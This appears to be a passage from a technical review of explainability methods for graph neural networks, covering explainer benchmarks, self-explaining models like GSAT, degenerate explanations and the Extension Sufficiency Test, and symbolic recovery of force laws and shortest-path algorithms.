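| GraphMask | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 12.43 |

Other methods rarely beat Integrated Gradients or Input × Gradient (which multiplies each input by its derivative) on any task. The researchers recommend Input × Gradient because it is nearly as good as Integrated Gradients and much faster.

Saliency had a perfect stability score of 1.00, but its feature rankings were barely better than random. Six of the eight methods, including saliency, involve no randomness, so they score 1.00 whether their explanations are right or wrong. The stability score here only shows which explainers users need to run more than once.

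A ranking can still be useful when its pertinence is near or below 0.5, because ties count against the explainer. Suppose a prediction depends on only one of two edges, and the explainer correctly ranks that edge first. Half of all random rankings do the same and tie with it, so a perfect explanation scores only 0.5. Feature scores can also be lower if the replacement values come from an unrepresentative example of the other class.

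The metric may also favour the winning methods. Pertinence measures the effect of removing or replacing inputs, which is roughly what these gradient methods estimate. He and colleagues had already found that edge gradients and edge removal give similar scores. The benchmark also leaves out PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, because the researchers required every method to handle all the tasks, score both edges and features, and have an open-source licence. SubgraphX had done best in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues.

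Three of the five authors work for units of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which may explain the emphasis on speed and reproducibility. Their software is proprietary, so other researchers can't simply rerun the benchmark.

### A controlled test on random graphs

*Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) tests GNNExplainer on networks trained to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes, a problem with a well-understood answer. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, edges join nodes at random, so most nodes have a similar number of neighbours. Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, and new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected ones, which creates a few large hubs.

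Each node had four features: its degree (number of neighbours), its neighbours' average degree, how often its neighbours are joined to each other, and its core number. A node's core number is the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ neighbours.

Every network reached 100% accuracy. The researchers expected degree to be the most important feature, but GNNExplainer often ranked neighbour degree or core number as high or higher. The rankings also changed with the type of network, the number of layers, the size of the node states and even the random seed. Only the feature that measures links among neighbours consistently ranked as unimportant, as expected.

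Changing the random seed can change the solution that training finds, and it can also change the mask that GNNExplainer produces for the same network. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov say that they can't tell which happened. Running GNNExplainer repeatedly on one fixed network would help separate the two effects.

Their expectation about degree also tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. When a Barabási–Albert graph is built in the usual way, with each new node adding three edges, almost every node has a core number of exactly 3. Core numbers in an Erdős–Rényi graph vary, so a GNN could classify the graphs perfectly from core number alone. The study is good evidence that GNNExplainer's rankings don't reveal how GNNs in general solve this problem, but weaker evidence that any one ranking is wrong.

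### Comparing different networks

Most metrics compare several explainers on one network. Comparing networks is harder, because a fall of 0.2 in the predicted probability may be large for one network and small for another. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* therefore introduces AIM, a framework that checks whether the predicted class changes. To test sufficiency, AIM samples subgraphs that contain the explanation and counts how often the class stays the same. To test necessity, it samples subgraphs that lack part of the explanation and counts how often the class changes. Eight further metrics cover agreement with planted answers, stability, and the quality of explanations for whole classes.

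All five networks in the study were at least 92% accurate on BA-2motifs, an artificial dataset with planted motifs. Explanations for a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a standard design with no built-in explanations, scored 0.51 for overlap with these motifs. Those for an attentional network scored only 0.26. Of three networks that compare their input with learned patterns, one nearly matched GIN and two scored 0.33. The paper concludes that interpretable components don't guarantee good explanations.

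These scores depend on the explainer as well as the network. In a preliminary test on GIN, Integrated Gradients scored 0.50 and GNNExplainer 0.25. The researchers also chose each explainer and cutoff partly to maximise agreement with the planted answers, which a user without those answers couldn't do.

AIM also tests whether a network bases its predictions on the patterns it has learned. If it does, altering those patterns should change the network's explanations for individual graphs. The explanations often barely changed, which suggests that the networks relied on the patterns less than their designers intended.

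### Tests with people

Few researchers test whether explanations help anyone. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* compares 20 works on explaining GNNs, including itself, by 12 criteria, none of which concerns human users. Nerini and colleagues leave such tests to future work, although they justify their limit of 100 changes by what a person can meaningfully inspect.

The studies that do involve people mostly collect opinions. In *GnnXemplar*, 60 participants each made five choices between a written explanation and a drawing of a subgraph with the same content. They preferred the text in 200 of 300 cases, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the drawing. For *GraphXAIN* (2024), machine-learning researchers and practitioners rated three kinds of explanation on eight questions about qualities such as satisfaction and convincingness. In *From Nodes to Narratives*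 (2025), the paper's own authors evaluated explanations on only ten classification tasks, though they didn't know which method had produced which explanation.

People can also judge an explanation's plausibility instead of its faithfulness. In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), participants read a sentence from a film review and were asked to choose the explanation that best gave the rational cause of its positive or negative sentiment. A participant following these instructions would reject a faithful explanation of a network that relied on an actor's name.

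*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) comes closer to testing understanding. It considers both simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone reproduce the prediction, and relevance to what would change the prediction. When simulatability was high, people accepted explanations more readily if they were also relevant in this way. But people can accept a wrong explanation. A more direct test would compare how well people with and without explanations predict the network's output on new graphs, or find a fault that the researchers had planted.

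## Self-explaining networks: explanations built into the model

Most of the explainers described so far examine a network after training, so their answers may not match what the network did. A self-explaining GNN produces its explanation on the way to the prediction. The usual design has two parts. An extractor $e$ scores the nodes or edges of the graph $G$ and selects a subgraph, and a classifier $g$ predicts from that subgraph:

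$$f(G)=g(e(G))$$

The user receives the subgraph as the explanation. Training adjusts both parts together, with a penalty that discourages the extractor from passing on the whole graph.

### How GSAT selects edges

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, introduced GSAT, which later studies often use as their test case. It works as follows:

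1. A GNN computes a state for every node.
2. For each edge, a small neural network takes the states of the two endpoints and returns a probability $p_{uv}$.
3. During training, GSAT keeps each edge with that probability and drops it otherwise, drawing again on every pass.
4. The same GNN, with a different last layer, runs on the remaining graph and makes the prediction.

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the probabilities:

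$$-\ln P(y\mid G_S)+\beta\sum_{(u,v)\in E}c(p_{uv}),\qquad c(p)=p\ln\frac{p}{r}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

Here $G_S$ is the graph after random dropping, $c(p)$ is the penalty on an edge that is kept with probability $p$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $r$ is a default probability, usually 0.7. With $r = 0.7$, the penalty before multiplying by $\beta$ is 0 for an edge with probability 0.7, 0.36 for an edge that is certain to be kept, and 1.20 for an edge that is certain to be dropped.

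GSAT therefore drops edges at random unless the classifier depends on them, rather than looking for a small subgraph. Suppose the classifier depends on all three edges of an NO₂ group. If each edge is kept with probability 0.7, all three are present only 34% of the time, so training pushes their probabilities towards 1. In a molecule with 31 bonds, this adds about 1.1 to the penalty, while making every bond certain would add 11.1. The explanation consists of the edges whose probabilities end up near 1.

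Dropping messages at random matters because a network can undo a fixed weight. If attention multiplies a message by 0.1, a later layer can multiply it by 10, but it cannot recover a message that was dropped. When Miao and colleagues replaced the random dropping with fixed weights, performance fell more than in any of their other ablations.

On a dataset of mutagenic molecules, GSAT scored 99.6 for ranking the NO₂ and NH₂ groups above everything else, where 100 is perfect and 50 is random. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask scored between 60.9 and 62.2. GSAT also didn't reduce accuracy on images of digits, which the GNN classified correctly 96.2% of the time with GSAT and 95.7% without it.

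These scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with chemists. PGExplainer and GraphMask found the expected groups early in their own training but lost them later, while their objective kept improving. Miao and colleagues call this overfitting, but it could also mean that the networks being explained didn't rely only on those groups.

### Prototypes and additive networks

Prototype models such as ProtGNN and PGIB learn a set of typical patterns for each class and predict from how closely parts of the input resemble them. This comparison also explains the prediction. Finding the matching parts during training requires a computationally intensive tree search. In principle, the prototypes also show which patterns the network associates with a class as a whole.

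*Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by masking the prototypes with the highest weights. The predictions of ProtGNN and PGIB did not change much, as they should have if the networks relied on those prototypes. This agrees with the AIM study's finding that altering learned patterns often barely affected a network's explanations.

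Their alternative, GraphOracle, collects subgraphs by random walks, measures how similar the input's state is to each subgraph's state, and predicts from these similarities. It trains up to 12.76 times faster. But similar states don't guarantee that the input contains the subgraph. Also, if several layers process the similarities, a weight in the last layer may not correspond to a single subgraph.

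Additive graph networks sum the contributions of individual features instead of selecting a subgraph. The best-known one, GNAN, learns a one-variable function for each feature and applies it to each node separately. Another learned function scales each contribution by the distance between nodes, and the model adds up the results. Plots of all these functions together show the whole model.

The drawback is that features can't interact. In graphs of the same shape, an oxygen atom contributes the same amount whether its neighbour is nitrogen or carbon, so GNAN cannot represent an NO₂ group as a unit. *SuperMAN* (2025) extends GNAN by letting one neural network process a group of features together. This can improve accuracy, but users get one explanation for the group instead of a curve for each feature. The grouped features also belong to the same node, so SuperMAN still cannot model interactions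 between neighbouring atoms.

### The argument for extracting a subgraph

The extractor-classifier design doesn't restrict the network this much, and the case for trusting its explanations is short:

1. The classifier receives only the subgraph.
2. Once the subgraph is fixed, nothing else in the graph can affect the prediction.
3. Therefore the subgraph contains the reason for the prediction.

The premise that the classifier receives just the explanation is only roughly true in GSAT, because edges outside the explanation are still present about 70% of the time during training. But the argument would fail even if the premise were exactly true. The extractor uses the whole graph to select the subgraph, so it can work out the answer first and encode it in the selection.

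Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, demonstrate this with an artificial dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains randomly connected red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node that have no edges. The correct label is "yes" if there are more blue nodes than red ones. Consider this network:

- The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones, and the green node otherwise.
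- The classifier outputs "yes" if it receives the violet node and "no" if it receives the green one.

The network classifies every graph correctly, and its explanation for every "yes" is the violet node. But every graph has a violet node, so its presence can't be evidence for any answer. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate. Swapping the roles of green and violet gives another network that is just as accurate, with the explanations reversed.

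Locality partly protects against this. The violet node has no neighbours, so message passing alone would give it the same state in every graph, and its score could not depend on the colour counts. But the researchers used networks with a readout in every layer, which makes the counts available to every node. With a purely local extractor and a fixed threshold for selecting nodes, a node could encode only what lies within its receptive field, but in a small molecule that may be most of the graph.

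### The theorem

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that several popular training objectives permit degenerate explanations. They make four assumptions:

- The correct label is a fixed function of the graph.
- Every graph contains the same set of marker nodes, one for each class. (In RBGV these are the green and violet nodes.)
- The extractor is "hard", which means it gives each node either a score of 1 or a fixed low score. The low score is $r$ in GSAT and 0 in some other models.
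- The extractor selects at least one node.

Then an extractor that selects the marker for the correct class and a classifier that reads this marker can together reach the lowest possible expected loss. The theorem covers GSAT and the related models LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN.

In a version of GSAT that scores nodes, perfect predictions make the prediction error zero. Nodes with score $r$ add nothing to the loss, and the one selected node adds $\log(1/r)$ times the penalty's strength. The extractor must select at least one node, so no explanation can have a lower loss. Highlighting 30 blue nodes would add 30 times as much, so the penalty meant to keep explanations short favours the marker over a fuller explanation.

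A marker can have several nodes, and it can be absent from some graphs. In an extended version of the theorem, the extractor uses irrelevant subgraphs as its code. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, the loss is no higher than with it.

Miao and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that GSAT can ignore misleading correlations. They proved that if a subgraph and the label determine each other, apart from random noise, then that subgraph is optimal for the information objective that GSAT approximates. But the selected marker and the label also determine each other, so the marker is optimal too.

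Neither theorem predicts which solution training will reach. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues show only that the objective does not rule out degenerate explanations.

### Testing the tests

Several of the usual faithfulness tests work poorly on the violet node. Deleting it changes the output because the classifier reads it, so the node passes as necessary. Deleting edges changes nothing, because the label depends only on the nodes' colours. Keeping only the explanation can also fail as a test. A graph with a single green node has zero red and zero blue nodes, so the two counts are equal, the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays "no".

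Azzolin, Teso and colleagues therefore propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). For an explanation $R$ of the prediction for $G$, it is

$$\text{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. EST keeps the explanation, deletes any mixture of the other nodes and edges, and reports the largest change. Trying every mixture would take too long, so in practice it samples them at random.

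Researchers can also deliberately plant degenerate explanations in a network, including ones that look right to a person. They used these networks as a benchmark because the explanations are known to be wrong. A sufficiency test rejects an explanation if any of up to 50 permitted changes alters the prediction or makes it highly uncertain. The table shows the percentage of explanations that six of the eight tests rejected, as a range over three networks. Higher is better.

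| Dataset | $\text{Fid}^-$ | Robust $\text{Fid}^-$ | Swapping the rest of the graph | $\text{Fid}^+$ | Changing the relevance scores | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12–32 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 15–27 | 5–50 | 48–49 |
| MNISTsp (digits) | 65–93 | 99 | 99 | 38–58 | 91–95 | 100 |
| Mutagenicity | 21–70 | 70–75 | 99 | 4–5 | 55–69 | 94–97 |
| SST2P (sentences) | 8–51 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 9–44 | 23–42 | 49–62 |

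EST had the highest rejection rate in 7 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset. In two others it was one point behind, at 49% against 50%. On Mutagenicity, swapping the rest of the graph had a higher rejection rate than EST for all three networks, but swapping also rejects good explanations. When the researchers trained networks to highlight everything relevant, on RBGV and MNISTsp, swapping rejected 35% to 93% of the explanations and EST rejected only 1% to 7%.

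On RBGV, EST still missed about half of the bad explanations, partly because it deletes roughly half of the other nodes at random. If a graph has 70 blue nodes and 30 red ones, a random half almost never has a red majority. Taking more samples raised the rejection rate for GSAT to about 65%.

EST can also reject a sound explanation because the altered graph is unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider passing a misleading explanation worse. EST does not penalise an explanation for including irrelevant parts of the graph, so an explanation that contains the whole graph always passes.

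### What ordinary training produces

The researchers then trained the networks normally, choosing settings that favour short explanations. DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes, which the researchers set to 1% or 10%, far below the usual value. SMGNN penalises the size of the explanation. The table describes typical explanations from individual training runs, and its other entries are averages over several runs. It omits two DIR networks that were too inaccurate to analyse.

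| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | What the explanations highlighted | Rejected by EST | Rejected by $\text{Fid}^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100% | One red node or one blue node | 59.3% | 12.0% |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0% | The violet node for "no", one blue node for "yes" | 70.2% | 27.7% |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | The green and violet nodes for "no", nothing for "yes" | 86.8% | 54.1% |
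| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit and some background | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| Mutagenicity | GSAT | 80.6% | Individual atoms, such as carbon and nitrogen | 64.5% | 50.7% |
| Mutagenicity | SMGNN | 77.9% | Individual atoms, such as carbon and hydrogen | 75.2% | 61.9% |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | Every word | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5% | Punctuation and words like "the" | 49.5% | 37.8% |
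| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words | 4.3% | 1.7% |

Degenerate explanations therefore sometimes arise unintentionally. The same design can produce informative explanations on one dataset and useless ones on another, and the model's accuracy does little to show which. For example, SMGNN highlighted emotional words in sentences but empty background in images. GSAT's perfect score on SST2P is an example of padding, since its explanation was the whole sentence.

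The Mutagenicity results are harder to interpret because nobody knows what a correct explanation of these networks would be. Carbon and hydrogen atoms alone provide little information about mutagenicity, and the tests also indicate that the explanations are incomplete, but the networks may also be unreliable on altered molecules.

In the RBGV run that produced GSAT's one-node explanations, $\text{Fid}^-$ rejected only 0.9% of them, while EST rejected 58.7%. A single blue node is relevant to the question, but it doesn't show that the network has to compare two totals.

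### The smallest subgraph and the full set of causes

An earlier paper, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025), explains why GSAT would settle on one blue node. It analyzes the training objectives of several self-explaining networks, assuming a hard extractor, perfect accuracy, and a classifier that gives the true label for any graph, including a fragment. Under these assumptions, the loss is lowest exactly when each explanation is a smallest subgraph that keeps the predicted label. The paper first called these trivial explanations, and the published version calls them minimal explanations.

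A single blue node is the smallest graph with a blue majority, so it is the minimal explanation for "yes". The violet node alone does not qualify, because a graph without blue nodes should be labeled "no". Degenerate explanations become possible when the classifier only has to classify correctly the subgraphs its own extractor selects.

Minimal explanations can be uninformative even with a true classifier. For example, the rules "the graph has at least one edge" and "no node is isolated" both give "yes" on the five-node path A–B–C–D–E, and any single edge is a minimal explanation for both. The two rules have identical minimal explanations on every graph where they agree, so no collection of these explanations could reveal which rule a network follows.

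A prime implicant explanation is more demanding because the prediction must stay the same for every graph between the explanation and the full input, and no smaller part of the explanation may have this property. For "at least one edge", a single edge is still enough. For "no node is isolated", the explanation must touch every node, so on the path it needs three edges, such as A–B, B–C and D–E. The two rules now get different explanations, but the explanation for the second rule grows with the graph, and finding such explanations can require checking an enormous number of subgraphs.

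The two kinds of explanation coincide when a positive label depends only on whether the graph contains some pattern, such as a ring or an NO₂ group. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues see this as a good reason to use self-explaining networks for such tasks. Even then, the explanation may not include every cause. For the molecule with two redundant NO₂ groups, it contains only one.

### Proposed repairs

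Researchers who build similar models for text encountered degenerate explanations earlier and proposed several remedies. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues doubt that these will work for graphs. One remedy is to have the extractor and the classifier share an encoder, but GSAT already does this. Another is to train an additional network to predict the label from whatever the extractor left out, so that the extractor has to include all the useful evidence. DIR does something similar and still highlighted the violet node. A third is to train the classifier on random subgraphs so that it learns their true labels, but in a counting task, deleting random nodes can change the true label, so the training examples would contradict each other.

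In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that faithfulness is closely tied to whether a network's explanations agree with each other, so training can improve faithfulness directly. They found that explanations from GSAT and SMGNN on four datasets disagreed mostly about unimportant features. Their fine-tuning method improved explanations on several measures without changing the architecture. But it may not help with degenerate explanations, since a network that always selects violet for "yes" and green for "no" can be perfectly consistent.

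*Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025) attributes the differences between networks trained with different random seeds to weak limits on the size of explanations, which allow padding. It finds that combining several networks reduces the effect of the padding. Stricter limits may not solve the problem, because they also reward the network for encoding the answer in a single node.

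Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues propose giving the network another way to express what a subgraph cannot. Their dual-channel GNN combines a self-explaining network with a simple rule based on the sum of all the node features:

$$\text{rule}(G)=\sigma\Big(W\sum_{u\in G}x_u\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns each total into a number between 0 and 1. If the features record only whether a node is red or blue, the sum is just the two counts. A weight of −1 for red and +1 for blue then states the correct rule, "more blue than red", which no subgraph can convey. A small network learns how much to rely on each channel.

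On a red-and-blue counting task, the trained network relied only on the rule and was 100% accurate. Disabling the rule reduced accuracy to 50%. On a task where the graph had to contain both a ring and at least two red nodes, the network used the rule to check for the red nodes and the subgraph to find the ring. Adding the rule to SMGNN raised its accuracy on two sets of unfamiliar graphs for this task, from 55% to 93% and from 75% to 98%. On a task that depended only on shapes, it raised accuracy on one unfamiliar set and lowered it on another, from 62% to 43%.

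The rule helps only where simple totals of the features partly predict the answer. On the mutagenicity data, the dual-channel networks relied entirely on the subgraph, so their explanations have the same weaknesses as before.

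## Learned procedures: recovering equations and algorithms from the shared rule

Two different rules can have identical minimal explanations, so an explanation made of nodes and edges may not reveal the network's procedure. To tell such rules apart, we can study the functions the network learned instead of the inputs it used.

The message function is a good place to start because it has a fixed role and takes only two node states and the features of one edge. The network reuses it at every edge, so a single graph supplies many examples of what it does.

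In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues used the shared rule to turn trained networks into equations through symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits data. The search program combines operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms into random formulas, alters the best ones, and keeps the most accurate formula at each level of complexity.

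Splitting the network into functions makes this search feasible. Suppose the program has to try a billion formulas to find the message function and another billion to find the update function. Searching for both at once would mean trying every pair, or $10^{18}$ in total. A trained network supplies the inputs and outputs of each function separately, so two billion attempts are enough. When Cranmer and colleagues ran the program on the raw data for six particles without a network, the program returned a meaningless formula that fit poorly.

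### Force laws from simulated particles

Newtonian mechanics has the same form as a message-passing layer. Each pair of particles exerts a force, the forces on a particle add up, and its acceleration is the total divided by its mass. A network trained to predict accelerations could therefore use forces as its messages, but nothing in the training data tells it to. Cranmer and colleagues tested whether it would:

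1. They simulated 4 or 8 particles under known forces, such as springs or inverse-square attraction, in two and three dimensions.
2. They trained a GNN with an edge between every two particles to predict each particle's acceleration.
3. In some versions, they restricted the messages during training so that only a few components could carry information.
4. They checked whether the messages matched the true forces.
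5. They used symbolic regression to fit a formula to the message component that varied most.

They compared four ways of training. The standard network's messages had 100 numbers, and the bottleneck network's had one number per spatial dimension. The L1 network also used 100 numbers, but its training added a penalty proportional to their absolute size. The KL network used 100 noisy numbers, with a penalty for the information they carried. In the table, an $R^2$ of 1 means that the main message components are exact linear combinations of the true force components, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

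| Training | $R^2$, 2D springs | Prediction error, 2D springs | $R^2$, 2D charges | Prediction error, 2D charges | Force laws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.016 | 49 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.947 | 50 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 | 1.000 | 0.045 | 0.004 | 52 | 6 of 8 |
| KL | 0.883 | 1.7 | 0.185 | 60 | 4 of 8 |

The standard network predicted the motion of springs almost as accurately as the bottleneck and L1 networks, but its messages looked nothing like forces. The L1 network had the same problem with electric charges. So a network's accuracy is weak evidence of whether we can read its message function.

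To choose among formulas of different lengths, Cranmer and colleagues looked for the largest relative drop in error for each unit of added complexity. For a force that weakens in proportion to distance, in two dimensions, the error fell from 2.48 to 0.47 as the complexity rose from 14 to 16. Raising it further to 22 only reduced the error to 0.38. The formula at 16 was

$$\frac{4.59\,m_2\,\Delta y-15.5\,m_2\,\Delta x}{r^2}$$

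where $m_2$ is the mass of the particle sending the message, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the displacements between the particles, and $r$ is the distance.

### What the messages leave undetermined

This formula has the right dependence on distance, but it differs from the true force in two ways. It mixes the horizontal and vertical directions, and it leaves out the receiving particle's mass, although the true force is proportional to both masses. Neither difference affects the predictions, because the update function can separate the directions again and the receiver's mass cancels when we convert force to acceleration.

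More generally, a network's messages are never unique. If we double every message and change the update function to halve the total, the network's outputs stay the same. Cranmer and colleagues give an argument for how far this freedom extends. Leaving mass aside, suppose that a network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and write $\phi$ for its update function and $e_1$ and $e_2$ for two messages. With only one neighbour, $\phi(e_1)$ must equal the force from that neighbour. With two neighbours, the forces add up, so

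$$\phi(e_1+e_2)=\phi(e_1)+\phi(e_2)$$

The update function must therefore be linear in the messages. If the messages have as many components as the force and $\phi$ loses no information, we can invert $\phi$, so the messages are a linear transformation of the true forces.

When the messages have 100 components, $\phi$ cannot be inverted. In a two-dimensional simulation, it can ignore 98 of the 100 independent directions, so the messages can vary in those directions without affecting any prediction. This probably explains why the standard network's messages were unreadable.

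Recovering the force itself therefore requires reading the message and update functions together, since two networks can learn the same law with very different messages. Energies have a similar ambiguity. Cranmer and colleagues also trained a network whose messages were single numbers that added up to the system's energy. For charged particles, the recovered formula contained the correct term, proportional to $q_1q_2/r$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the charges, but also terms that didn't depend on position, which don't affect how the particles move.

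### A formula for dark matter

The researchers knew the right answer in these simulations. They then turned to a problem with no known answer and trained a network to predict how much denser than average the matter is around a halo, which is a clump of dark matter. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos. The researchers connected halos within about 150 million light years of each other and trained the network with the L1 penalty.

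Only one of the 100 message components carried information. The other 99 varied less than a hundred-thousandth as much. Symbolic regression on the message and update functions gave

$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

where $\hat\delta_i$ is the predicted excess density, $M_i$ and $M_j$ are the halos' masses, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and the $C$s are constants. The fitted value of $C_7$ is about 20, so a neighbour's contribution stays nearly constant up to a certain distance and then drops sharply. The formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand.

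The researchers also repeated the whole procedure without the densest fifth of the halos, and obtained a formula of the same form. They then tested the formula and the network on the halos they had left out:

| | Error on training halos | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula works better than the network on unfamiliar halos, which is an excellent result for astrophysicists. It is a problem for anyone auditing the network, because the two behave differently on the inputs where an auditor would most like to predict the network's behaviour. The researchers had also refitted the formula's constants to the halo data, so the final formula describes the halos more directly than it describes the network.

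Later work has extended the method. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that researchers trained a GNN on 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, planets and large moons, and extracted a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) limits messages to one or two numbers so that symbolic regression can find equations for quantities that vary over space and time.

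A bottleneck requires the designer to know how many numbers a message needs. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) removed this requirement by pruning message components during training. They recovered the force law in all four systems they tested, including electric charges, for which the L1 penalty had failed. They contrast this with earlier work in which transformers predicted planetary orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples. The comparison favours GNNs partly because their designers had built in the assumption that forces act between pairs and add up.

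Most of this evidence comes from simulations, where simple laws generate the data. Jespersen (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, argues that GNNs are easier to interpret than other deep learning architectures because their workings resemble physics. But only one in six of the articles the review covers outside instrumentation applied GNNs to real data.

### Shortest paths as message passing

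Some tasks call for an algorithm, a sequence of steps, instead of an equation. The standard example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the length of the shortest path from a source node to every other node. It starts with a distance of 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else. It then repeats one step:

$$d_v^{t+1}=\min_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\big(d_u^t+w_{uv}\big)$$

where $d_v^t$ is the distance recorded at node $v$ after $t$ steps, $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$, and $w_{vv}$ is 0. This is a message-passing layer. The message is the neighbour's distance plus the length of the edge, the aggregation is a minimum, and the update function passes the result on unchanged.

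On the path A–B–C–D–E, let A be the source, let the edges have lengths 2, 1, 3 and 1, and use 100 as the very large number:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 100 | 100 |

Because each layer is local, two layers find only paths with at most two edges. We can run the same two layers again to reach D and E.

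Researchers use the term "algorithmic alignment" for this match between an architecture and an algorithm. The slide deck *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* illustrates it by placing the loops of a GNN and of Bellman-Ford side by side. Researchers hope that an aligned network will learn the algorithm itself, and so work on graphs of any size. But alignment only makes the algorithm easy to represent, and training could still produce a network that does something else.

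### A guarantee for sparse networks

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved that, under certain conditions, a network with a low training loss must have learned Bellman-Ford. They considered networks with minimum aggregation and the loss

$$\text{average error on the training graphs}+\eta\times\text{number of nonzero parameters}$$

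where $\eta$ sets the price of each parameter. The training set must include a few specific small graphs, mostly short paths. If the loss is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value, the network's answers are nearly correct on every graph, however large. More exactly, each answer is within a fraction $M\varepsilon$ of the true distance over paths of at most $K$ edges, where $M$ is the number of nodes in the training graphs that the source can reach. The guarantee assumes that edge lengths are never negative and that they add up to less than the "very large number".

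The proof relies on counting parameters. Suppose the network has $L$ layers, and each message and update function is itself a small network with $m$ layers:

1. Each layer of each update function needs at least one nonzero weight to pass anything on, which takes $mL$ parameters.
2. $K$ of the message functions have to use both the neighbour's distance and the edge length. This takes at least $m$ parameters each, plus one more for the additional input, or $mK+K$ in total.
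3. Bellman-Ford needs exactly $mL+mK+K$ parameters, so no accurate network can be smaller.
4. The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be smaller than $\eta$. A network with even one unnecessary parameter would therefore have too high a loss.
5. A network this small can only rescale numbers, add edge lengths and take minimums. The training graphs then force the scales to be almost correct.

For two steps of Bellman-Ford, with two layers throughout, the count is $4+4+2=10$.

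An auditor can check this guarantee on a finished network by measuring the error on a few small graphs and counting the nonzero parameters. The guarantee doesn't ensure that training will succeed. The abstract of the published version (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the result only for a trained network that minimises the loss.

Gradient descent can't directly minimise a count of parameters, so in their experiments the researchers penalised the parameters' absolute sizes instead. A two-layer network trained this way met the theorem's conditions. On random graphs of 1,000 nodes, its error score was 0.0035, compared with 0.0183 for a network trained without the penalty. When the researchers ran each network three times in a row to cover six steps, the scores were 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it. Even without the penalty, single-run error didn't grow steadily with graph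 size, so minimum aggregation alone seems to provide some of the benefit.

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result with a penalty that gradient descent can minimise and only $K+1$ training graphs, all of them paths. But the network must have exactly $K$ layers, and the penalty and the edge lengths in the training graphs grow exponentially with $K$. They also prove that suitable training sets exist for a wider class of algorithms, including PageRank, which measures a node's importance. For most of these, they don't construct the training set, and they don't guarantee that gradient descent will find a good solution.

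Equivariance prevents graph neural networks from learning some algorithms. If the input doesn't mark the source, a network gives all nodes in a ring with equal edges the same state, although their distances from the source differ. In an experiment by Wittig and colleagues on 64-node graphs, a standard network that couldn't single out a node had an error of 0.97, compared with 0.0035 for one that could.

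### Failures on larger graphs

Without such guarantees, networks trained on small graphs can fail on larger ones, even though the shared rule lets them run on graphs of any size. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* describes a 2021 proof by Gilad Yehudai and colleagues that a network can have zero training error and still fail on larger graphs. In their experiments, gradient descent found such solutions. The networks could represent a correct solution, but the neighbourhoods in the larger graphs differed from those in training. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes such failures to local structure that depends on graph size.

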